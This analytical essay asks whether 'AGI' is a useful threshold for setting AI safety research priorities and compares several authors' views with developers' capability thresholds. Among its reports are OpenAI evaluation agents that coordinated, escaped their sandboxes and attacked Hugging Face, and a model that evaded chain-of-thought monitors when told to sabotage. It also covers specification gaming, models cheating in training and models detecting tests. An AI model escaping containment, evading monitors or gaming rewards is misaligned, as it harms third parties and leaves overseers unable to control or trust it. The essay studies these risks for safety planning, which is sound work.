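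Narayanan and Kapoor also want safeguards outside the model against particular kinds of harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse won't stop much fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop a lot of it, and they also work against human criminals. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the stages at which someone has to obtain materials and pass screening.

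Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor still want research on AI designs that are less prone to specification gaming, and they treat deception by AI as an important engineering problem. But they deny that this work should wait for, or aim at, a system called AGI. They expect better control and stronger defences to be useful whether or not a system counts as AGI, so that classification wouldn't change which projects they put first.

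Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception, for recursive self-improvement, in which AI becomes so good at improving AI research that each generation quickly produces a much stronger one. They doubt this will happen, because research also depends on computing costs, real-world data, and scientists trying ideas that aren't already popular. But they say they could be wrong, that the effects might then be discontinuous, and that researchers should build early warning systems. AGI would be a poor warning of recursive self-improvement, since either could arrive without the other. They are in effect accepting one specific threshold, and other researchers would use several such thresholds in place of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor have also started looking for evidence themselves, and in August 2026 they published an essay on two case studies, which concluded that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI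 research.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tests the distinction between capability and power. OpenAI was using cybersecurity tasks to evaluate AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. It had put them in separate sandboxes, or controlled testing environments, and expected each agent to work alone. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, investigators found that the agents managed to communicate, divided up the work, and got onto the internet. Many then reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, while looking for information that would help them complete their tasks or get round the evaluation. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as OpenAI had intended.

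Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents were responsible and called the incident a "warning shot".

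OpenAI had given these agents very little power, and they used their capability to get more. A sandbox limits a system only while the system can't find a way out, so a system can gain power that nobody gave it. The timing of the harm is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment and that bad behaviour would show up in trials before anyone trusted a system with much. These agents did their damage during a trial, to a company that had no part in it. The decades that society takes to adopt a technology didn't protect Hugging Face either, because it didn't have to adopt OpenAI's agents to become their target.

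Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, takes a much darker view of the incident. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. If Christiano is right, the agents' limited aims did more to contain the damage than the sandboxes did, which is an argument for working on alignment.

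Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who proposed the "normal technology" view, replied in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agree with the many security practitioners who blamed OpenAI for taking inadequate precautions, and they say that known control methods would have prevented the incident. On this account, the agents gained power because people had designed their environment badly, which is roughly what the distinction would predict. Kapoor and Narayanan still think an extra dollar does more good in control than in alignment. They would spend it on better control methods, on turning existing research into usable tools, and on changing companies so that staff use those tools. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

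They concede, though, that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underrated jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities across tasks, and so underestimated how fast AI could improve at something like cybersecurity. In 2025 they had written that people could keep AI a tool "regardless of capability level". Now they say that control isn't a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. This weaker claim is more believable. It implies that how much power people can withhold from AI depends on how capable the AI is and how good the controls are at the time.

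The incident weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's separation of capability from power, but it supports their claim that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for. The agents did damage because they were good at hacking and could coordinate, and they could have done the same damage while failing at most human jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan now call cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they want similar investment against other specific dangers, such as biological weapons.

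Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incident supports their view that AI's dangers will emerge gradually. The agents' behaviour caused a public outcry while they were still far from doing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. This fairly describes one incident, but the pattern may not last. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The agents' behaviour was also hard to reconstruct. MINT Research notes that the AI agents used to analyse the records kept leaving out evidence and making overconfident mistakes, and that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. Kapoor and Narayanan's plans for oversight rely partly on AI being good at this kind of analysis.

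### Choosing goals without AGI

Other critics reject the AGI line without relying on any claim about power. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as the guiding goal of the whole field. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is that people appear to agree about what they are trying to build because they all use the same word. Another is that vague goals produce bad science. If researchers don't specify what they are testing, they can interpret almost any result as progress and can publish an exploratory finding as a confirmed prediction.

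"Generality" has the same problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that machine learning researchers have meant by it, including the number of tasks a system can do, its performance on unfamiliar data, and its ability to surprise people. They also worry that incentives and luck can commit a field to one goal. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for decades for reasons that turned out to be misguided, while the industry invested in expert systems, an earlier kind of AI. They therefore recommend that the field pursue many specific goals at once and include a wider range of people in choosing them.

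The summary of *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* gives three reasons why a better definition wouldn't make AGI a good unifying goal. First, a field that needs many specific goals shouldn't have a single unifying one. Second, the term's cultural significance makes it harder to separate hype from reality, however carefully someone defines it. Third, if researchers do want a shared goal, it should be to benefit and support people.

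This argument works better against AGI as an ambition than against AGI as a danger. A safety researcher who talks about AGI may simply expect other people to build it, and giving up the goal wouldn't stop them. The demand for specificity still applies. A proposal that only promises to make AGI safe doesn't meet it, but Ruthenis's definition of general intelligence does, because it is precise enough that someone could, in principle, show he is wrong.

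Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or large-scale terrorism. They think many people in the field define it more narrowly, as work mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems. Under the narrower definition, an experiment on a current model counts only if the researchers also claim that the result will apply to later ones. Two teams could run similar experiments, and only the work of the team already worried about future catastrophes would count as safety research. Separating catastrophic risks from other harms also hides causes they share. For example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in their training data.

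Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rank every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. They anticipate the worry that this would disadvantage work on preventing catastrophes, and reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more, but offer no estimate.

People who want to reduce harm can't easily object to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's rule of ranking projects by how much they reduce expected harm, because the rule leaves open how likely each catastrophe is and how bad it would be. For the same reason, the rule alone doesn't determine which projects to fund. A group that shared Soares's forecasts could follow it and fund the projects he recommends, while a group that shared Narayanan and Kapoor's would fund monitoring and email filters.

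## The view that several capability thresholds should replace the single line

Narayanan and Kapoor would watch for only one milestone, recursive self-improvement. Helen Toner lists four points at which AI might change the world abruptly, and she would rather people talked about those than about AGI. Many AI developers already plan their safeguards in a similar way, using capability thresholds, which are named abilities that require different safeguards or research once AI has them.

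### A term that worked from a distance

Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The fuzziness did little harm in the early 2000s, when AI could read zip codes or filter spam and "AGI" usefully indicated something far more capable and general. No system was close to meeting any definition of AGI, so people could ignore the differences between definitions. They could also hope the differences would never matter. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, one system might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

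Progress has been uneven, and today's systems meet some definitions of AGI while falling well short of others. Toner imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3 with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. Experts often disagree in this way too. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature*, written by four people including two philosophers, which argues that AGI already exists by reasonable standards. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

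Jaggedness makes AGI a worse proxy for specific dangers. Suppose AI reaches human level in skill *i* at time *t<sub>i</sub>*. An AGI that must match people at everything arrives at the maximum of all the *t<sub>i</sub>*. A danger that needs only some of those skills arrives at the maximum over a smaller set, which can't be later and may be much earlier. The two dates are close if all the skills improve together, but they can move further apart as the *t<sub>i</sub>* spread out. A danger that needs one skill at far above human level could arrive after AGI.

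Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, reached a similar conclusion at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to Das, in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, he called the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless" now, because AI will be extremely weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands. Bengio was launching the International AI Safety Report, which describes a competition where an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. He said AI might already have dangerous capabilities, so scientists should evaluate those carefully and stop picturing a single AGI moment.

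Toner thinks people mainly use "AGI" either to say that AI still has a lot of room to improve or to predict that everything will change once it exists. For the first purpose she suggests "superintelligence", which she considers just as fuzzy but still distant enough to be useful. For the second, she wants people to name the event they expect and explain why it would change things. Her four options are:

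- fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to recursive self-improvement
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which could dispense with humans because it no longer needed them for energy, chips or anything else
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it

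These thresholds call for different research. A group preparing for automated AI research might study how to supervise AI researchers, while a group worried about moral status would need evidence about whether a system can suffer. A grant for "AGI preparedness" could pay for either. But Toner's list keeps some of the single line's ambiguity, because deciding whether an AI is as adaptable as humans still requires choosing which humans and which kinds of adaptation to consider.

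Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, defined one of these milestones in a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. People were arguing about whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. She thought it wasn't, because it couldn't do some useful things people do, such as run a profitable vending machine, but she didn't find the argument very interesting. Her alternative is a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

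To qualify, the AIs would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, etch silicon wafers and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran out. The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, since an AI might be able to run a power grid while people still did the physical work. Cotra counts this as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their own supply chain soon after AI becomes able to run it, and anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

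Self-sufficiency matters for human extinction because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. It is much less suitable as a signal to start safety work. Cotra points out that AIs might take over while still relying on people for physical tasks, and she says nobody should wait for a self-sufficient population of AIs before adopting alignment and control measures. She uses the milestone mainly to ask what an AI attempting a takeover would do first. It would presumably try to depend less on people, and researchers can look for signs of that in current systems.

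### Whether human-level ability is necessary or sufficient

Many people who avoid the word "AGI" still treat human-level ability as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* objects that no human has this level of ability if it means being the best at everything. The phrase may also lead people to think that an AI has to be conscious to be dangerous, which it doesn't. Even if everyone agreed that it meant "as good as people at all relevant tasks", a planner would still need to know whether an AI has to reach that level to pose a given danger, and whether reaching it is enough. If an AI can be dangerous without some human ability, planners can't assume it is safe because it lacks that ability.

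An AI can often make up for a weakness with an unrelated strength. Chess programs beat the best grandmasters by searching far more positions, though they were probably still worse at judging a position. Similarly, an AI with poor judgement about which experiments are promising might still speed up AI research by running a great many of them, so human-level ability probably isn't necessary for a large acceleration. It may not be sufficient either, because a single AI exactly as good as a human researcher adds only one researcher. A dramatic acceleration would also depend on the AI being cheap, fast and easy to copy, and on having enough computing power for its experiments.

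Takeover is a similar case. An AI that was excellent at hacking and strategy might be a threat even if it couldn't fold laundry or write a good joke. Matching one person also isn't sufficient by itself, since one person can't take over the world. Someone who fears takeover by human-level AI usually expects it to exist in millions of copies or to become superhuman soon afterwards, and those conditions are worth tracking directly.

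Having goals requires even less ability. Animals pursue goals without matching people at most tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept pursuing theirs across many steps. An AI's ability to keep a goal from one day to the next may depend more on whether its software gives it a memory than on how clever it is. People disagree about whether human-level ability guarantees that an AI has goals. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence can't be separated from pursuing goals, while others think a very capable system could just answer questions without having goals.

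AI could transform the economy without being able to do everything people do. If it could do all office work but no physical work, the effects would be enormous. AI that could do every job as well as people would presumably transform the economy eventually if it cost less than wages, although Narayanan and Kapoor would expect adoption to take decades.

Moral status has the weakest connection with human-level ability. Most people think animals deserve some consideration, even though animals would fail nearly any test of human skills. An AI that passed every such test might still feel nothing, and might describe suffering only because it had learned from human writing.

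Human-level ability isn't clearly necessary for any of these outcomes, and it is sufficient for some only with further assumptions. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* agrees that many serious risks don't require AGI, but says that loss of control does. Anyone who accepts that exception still needs to specify which part of AGI is responsible. If it is the ability to plan secretly over a long period, researchers can test for that separately.

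### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve AI developers and finds that they share the idea of capability thresholds, which it defines as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. One of the twelve, Magic, uses this idea even though it named its policy after AGI.

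Google DeepMind has explained most clearly how it chooses its thresholds. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company starts from the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of abilities a model would need for each, which it calls a critical capability level. This method avoids the question of general intelligence, since having most human skills is not necessary for reaching a critical level and may not be sufficient.

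#### Cyberattacks

The clearest case of a developer announcing that a model has crossed a capability threshold involves OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

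OpenAI gave Astra a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attack. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra met the threshold.

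The threshold required OpenAI to guard against both criminals using Astra and Astra attacking systems on its own initiative, during development as well as after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation, monitoring that can alert staff to stop a task, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests when OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

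This result is encouraging, but OpenAI later warned that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to commit sabotage. OpenAI sees this as a reason to develop ways of checking alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought. A research group could prioritize this work because of Astra's cyber ability and its evasion of monitors, without deciding whether Astra is AGI.

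#### Biological weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and helping them make new ones (CB-2). *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial guide to the company's safety policy, lists both among the threats that Anthropic assesses. The distinction matters for research because the two tasks require different kinds of help. Someone copying a known weapon mostly needs instructions and practical advice, so researchers can test how much a model helps untrained people and how well its refusals withstand attempts to bypass them. A team trying to design a new weapon might already have the practical skills and want original science from the model, which is harder to test safely.

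Anthropic doesn't assess every model from scratch. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced its policy evaluations by saying that the new model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This comparison saves effort, but it is risky because capabilities are jagged, and a model could be no better overall and still be better at biology. The comparison is only safe if someone also checks the dangerous skills individually.

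Google DeepMind has one critical level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for significant risks that arise earlier. A model at the critical level needs protection against theft, safeguards against misuse, and a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

#### Automating AI research

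Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* sets its threshold for AI research at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. This is much less demanding than Toner's fully automated research. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual pace. If progress depended only on working time, research would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. AI would have to take over half the work to double the speed and 90% to make it ten times as fast. The formula leaves out limits on computing power, which may slow research, but it shows that a lab could cross Anthropic's threshold with people still doing half the work.

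The acceleration is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the same lab would have progressed without AI. Google DeepMind proposes to use evidence about its own progress as well as tests of the model. With weapons, it has to allow for outsiders trying harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model. But it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so its experience as a lab is reasonable evidence of what a model can do.

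Google DeepMind treats this ability as dangerous because it could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks of every kind. Its policy requires better protection against theft once a model reaches the critical level, and safeguards before the company releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. The research needed includes measuring the acceleration and working out how to supervise AI that does research inside the lab.

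### Vagueness, caution and missing dangers

These thresholds have fuzzy edges too. OpenAI's first condition for Critical mentions "many" well-defended systems, and the expert assessments OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. Another assessor might have wanted more. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments often involve subjective judgement. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether the few humans left in the AI supply chain are replaceable. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that jaggedness also exists within a single domain, where an AI can combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. A model might therefore pass the hardest hacking test and fail an easy one.

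A disagreement about whether Astra can break into many systems is easier to resolve than one about whether it is AGI, because assessors can test Astra on more systems.

Developers also act before they are sure. In August 2026 OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it confirmed the judgement on September 1. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, before then, the preliminary evidence and the Hugging Face incident together had made work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. Google DeepMind similarly uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn staff if a model could reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

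This caution makes a vague boundary less of a problem, because a developer that prepares early doesn't need to know exactly when a model crosses it. But outsiders learn little about what a model can do from the phrase "cannot rule out". It may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it has reached the top score on the available tests. If developers say it about every new model, research groups can't use it to choose between projects, and they would do better to examine the test results themselves.

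The company that benefits from releasing a model usually also decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises DeepMind's policy for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The policy lets DeepMind move an alert threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level. DeepMind may also consider whether competitors have already released similar models with few safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the process behind it was breaking down. These are good reasons to want independent evaluators, but not for returning to a single AGI threshold, since a company could interpret "AGI" even more freely.

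A more serious problem is that a list may leave out the danger that arrives. Google DeepMind derives its levels from foreseeable routes to harm, so they can't cover a route nobody has thought of. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that people are already overlooking the most important threshold, superhuman strategic ability in an AI agent. Such an agent might not be the best hacker or biologist, but it could work out how to get experts in those fields to serve its goals.

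A listed danger can also come from models below its threshold. OpenAI had never rated the agents that attacked Hugging Face as Critical, since Astra, the first model it placed at that level, took no part in the attack. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, which suggests that it applied them in too few places. A policy that requires safeguards only before release has the same gap. Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse, for example, don't require safeguards on internal use, although its thresholds for misalignment do when that use is high-risk.

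A research group can respond by keeping some of its budget for dangers that aren't on anyone's list, and Google DeepMind says it continues to look for new areas of risk. The AGI line has a limited advantage here, because someone who prepares for a system that can do everything doesn't have to predict which ability will cause the harm. But that person would have had no particular reason to prepare for the July attack, because those agents fell well short of doing everything.

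People still need a short name for what is coming. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* compares the debate to saying "Let's go to New York!" while standing in Times Square, where the phrase is no longer useful as a direction. The post argues for more precise terms, as Toner does, but it also treats disagreement about AGI as a sign that AGI is close. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the older term by comparing the situation to approaching the Bay Area, since travellers can disagree about where the Bay Area begins and still know that they are nearly there. The comparison is a fair defence of "AGI" as a word for the general direction of progress, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know when AI has reached a particular capability threshold.

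Developers still rely on general measures of ability to decide when to look for specific abilities. Anthropic's policy requires a new discussion of the risks when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, among other evidence, to decide whether an updated model needs another full assessment. A large rise in overall ability is a good reason to test a model again, but the test results are a better guide to which safeguards or research it needs.

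## The view that safety work can span architectures, and the objection that the algorithm decides

Developers can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, but a research group choosing projects now may be preparing for a system that nobody has built. The group can't know the system's architecture (its network design, training method and surrounding software). Some researchers think much safety work can go ahead anyway, because its results would be useful under several architectures. Two people who hold this view could disagree about whether Astra is AGI and still fund the same projects.

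The argument has three steps:

1. Some failures come from the task of directing a capable optimiser (a system that searches for ways to do well on an objective), however its developers built it.
2. Research on those failures should therefore pay off under several architectures.
3. So researchers can start before anyone settles what AGI is.

Specification gaming shows why people find this persuasive. A game-playing program called PlayFun once paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Years later, developers trained language models on tasks whose answers software could check, and bugs in some training environments let the models succeed by lying and cheating. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) includes both examples, although Byrnes is a leading critic of relying on today's methods for future AI. In each case, the designers' score differed from what they wanted, and a system that was good at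 raising the score exploited the difference. This explanation doesn't depend on the system being a transformer, or even a neural network.

The second step is less secure, because a problem can persist in a new architecture where its solutions no longer work. Someone can ask a language model for help making paperclips without it planning to turn the world into paperclips, partly because it learned from the writing of people who would find that absurd. Learning from human text prevents many cases of specification gaming, but only in AIs that learn that way. A group has to check separately whether the problem it studies will persist and whether its solution will still work.

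### Early versions of the argument

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Dario Amodei as lead author, turned worries about advanced AI into problems for machine learning researchers, such as harmful side effects, gaming of the reward, dangerous mistakes during learning, and failures in situations unlike the training data. A robot that breaks a vase because it is rewarded only for speed has a side-effects problem at any level of intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016) focused on issues that could arise over the following five to ten years. The paper is a good precedent for starting early, but it describes problems in machine learning systems, so it doesn't show that they would persist under every possible architecture.

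In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) asked why anyone should study the safety of AGI before it exists. Their practical answer was that cities make buildings safe against earthquakes that will probably never happen. They admitted that researchers could only guess at the technology, algorithms and structure of a future AGI. But when they compared several groups' research agendas, they found that the same problems kept appearing, such as specifying the right goals, getting an AI to cooperate when people try to correct it, and making its decisions understandable. Even an agenda from Berkeley that had almost no connection with AGI shared several of these problems.

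This overlap is some evidence that researchers don't need to agree about AGI to find the same problems worth studying. It is weaker evidence that the problems are independent of architecture, because much of the theory that Everitt and colleagues surveyed models AI as a rational agent choosing actions to achieve a goal, and people who start from the same model tend to notice the same difficulties. The survey also reports Eric Drexler's objection that an AGI needn't be that kind of agent at all.

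In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) tried more deliberately to find concepts that would still apply if AI paradigms shifted. They avoided "superintelligence" and defined *prepotent* AI as technology whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not then stop or reverse. It might do this by outperforming the world's scientists, copying itself too quickly for anyone to respond, or manipulating whole nations. None of these requires human-level or fully general intelligence, just as a virus can kill an animal by copying itself without being more intelligent than the animal.

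ARCHES examines 29 research directions, which it classifies by the number of people and AI systems involved and by whether the work helps people understand, instruct or control AI. These categories don't refer to any algorithm. But Critch and Krueger warn that a method that works on present systems and fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security and so make things worse. They treat the question of which methods will generalise as a research problem in itself.

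Later lists have stayed closer to the technology of their time. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) updated the field's list of problems, partly in response to the large models that had recently appeared, and grouped them under robustness, monitoring, alignment and the hazards of deployment. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, later gave a talk, *Aligning Massive Models* (2023), that connected failures in current systems with those people fear in future ones. It concentrated on getting a system to conform to its designer's intended goals. That aim makes sense for almost any AI, but the methods for achieving it may suit far fewer systems.

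### How much different methods depend on the architecture

A test of behaviour depends very little on a system's design. For example, any AI that can operate a computer could take OpenAI's hacking test based on the Hugging Face incident, because assessors can judge what it does without knowing how it works.

Even so, how developers use such tests may depend on the architecture. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) points out that an AI that learns continuously might fail to understand something during a test but work it out later. The hacking tasks would still be useful for such a system, but a developer couldn't test it once and trust the result until the next version. A group could prepare by designing tests that assessors can repeat easily, or that measure how quickly a system picks up dangerous skills.

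Specification and oversight are similarly broad problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind researchers' plans for preventing severe harm from AGI. The researchers argue that any AI built with learning and search needs an accurate signal of whether its actions are good or bad. They therefore turn to amplified oversight, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems help people supervise AI. Developers will need such a signal for many architectures, but a particular method of producing it might require AIs that can explain themselves in human language.

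Some other methods need a trained network but not a particular kind. One way to detect misuse is to train a simple classifier on a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If the classifier can recognise the activations that accompany requests for help with a weapon, it can raise an alarm. Researchers could build one for a transformer or a different network, provided they can see the activations and have suitable training examples, but they would have to retrain it for each new network. If a network kept learning after release, the meaning of its activations might also change, and the classifier could become unreliable without anyone noticing.

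Monitoring a model's chain of thought depends on a narrower feature of current systems, their tendency to put much of their reasoning into words. This is partly due to their architecture. Shah and colleagues note that current designs give up some ability to reason through long sequences of steps so that training can run in parallel. A model can partly make up for this by writing its steps down, and a monitor can then read them. If developers switched to a design that did long reasoning internally, the monitor might have nothing useful to read. Astra has sometimes evaded such monitors, which suggests that the method could also weaken while AI is still based on language models.

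Still, a group need not always choose the method that depends least on the architecture. A monitor that works only on current models may prevent harm this year, and that benefit can justify the effort of building it even if those models are later replaced.

### What current agendas assume

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, largely avoids the argument about AGI. It focuses on general-purpose AI, which it defines without reference to human ability. Its glossary defines AGI, but the document doesn't use that definition to decide which research to include. Its priorities cover assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

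The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIRI, all writing in a personal capacity. People with very different views of AGI can therefore agree on a list of useful research. But the list is broad, and it is easier to agree on than which items to fund.

Shah and colleagues use AGI to set their scope. They plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave new risks from superintelligence for later. However, their choice of methods depends more on two assumptions about how AI will develop.

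The first assumption is that the current paradigm will continue, by which they mean that developers will keep increasing computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding more efficient algorithms. A new network design wouldn't necessarily break this assumption, so the plan could still work if another design replaced the transformer. They expect the paradigm to last because it has a large lead in expertise and money, its success discourages investment in alternatives, and no mature alternative shows similar promise.

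Google DeepMind also says that if progress within the current paradigm stalled, much of its research would become less relevant, but so would the dangers that research addresses. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, Google DeepMind would have to rethink its approach, because many of its plans would no longer be appropriate. The approach is therefore meant to cover several architectures within one broad paradigm.

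They also assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually. If so, researchers could test their methods as AI improves and prepare only for the next few increases in scale. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, since AI might speed up the research.

The paradigm assumption also affects which problems Shah and colleagues postpone. One is goal drift, in which an AI learns so much while running that its concepts change and its goals change with them. In 2025 they thought models' ability to learn while running was still far too weak to cause this, though they wanted researchers to keep watching it. Byrnes considers continuous learning a central feature of the AI he expects.

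### A worked example

Suppose a group can fund one of three projects and doesn't know whether developers will keep using transformers or replace them. The payoffs below are invented.

| Project | Transformers persist | Transformers replaced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transformer-specific | 10 | 1 |
| Architecture-spanning | 7 | 6 |
| Replacement-specific | 0 | 9 |

The architecture-spanning project can be the best bet beforehand, even though it is never the best choice in hindsight. If *p* is the probability that transformers persist, the expected payoffs are 1 + 9*p* for the transformer-specific project, 6 + *p* for the spanning project and 9 − 9*p* for the replacement-specific project. The spanning project beats the transformer-specific one when *p* is below 0.625, and the replacement-specific one when *p* is above 0.3. Between those values the group should fund the spanning project, and the group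 needs only a rough estimate of *p* to know this.

Suppose *p* is 0.5, so that the spanning project has the highest expected payoff, 6.5. If the group knew for certain which architecture to expect, it could choose the matching project and raise its expected payoff to 9.5, so that information would be worth 3. Learning whether people will call the system AGI would be worth nothing if the label affected none of the payoffs and was unrelated to the architecture, because the group would make the same choice either way.

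The label could be valuable if it were evidence about the architecture. Suppose there were a 90% chance that people would call the system AGI if developers had replaced transformers, but only a 30% chance if they hadn't. If the group learns that the system will count as AGI, *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the group should switch to the replacement-specific project. If it learns that the system won't count as AGI, *p* rises to 0.875, which favours the transformer-specific project. Knowing the label therefore raises the group's expected payoff by 1.1, to 7.6. But all of that gain comes from what the group learns about the architecture, and it would do better to investigate the architecture directly.

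Byrnes's view is close to this case. He doesn't count current language models as AGI, because they can't do things like found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He also believes they will never be able to. So if he learned a system was AGI in his sense, he would conclude it almost certainly used a different algorithm.

### Byrnes's case that the algorithm decides

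Byrnes expects AGI to share some algorithmic tricks with the human brain, and he calls it brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he offers the brain as evidence that a much more powerful kind of learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units running more or less the same learning algorithm. Eight billion people share this basic design, and someone who wants to learn industrial design or fly a drone can usually work out how without anyone redesigning their brain.

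Byrnes agrees that brain-like AGI would be machine learning, but he objects when people sometimes call it "just" another kind, because different algorithms can need quite different safety methods. He expects it to have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned games through reinforcement learning and planning, than with a language model.

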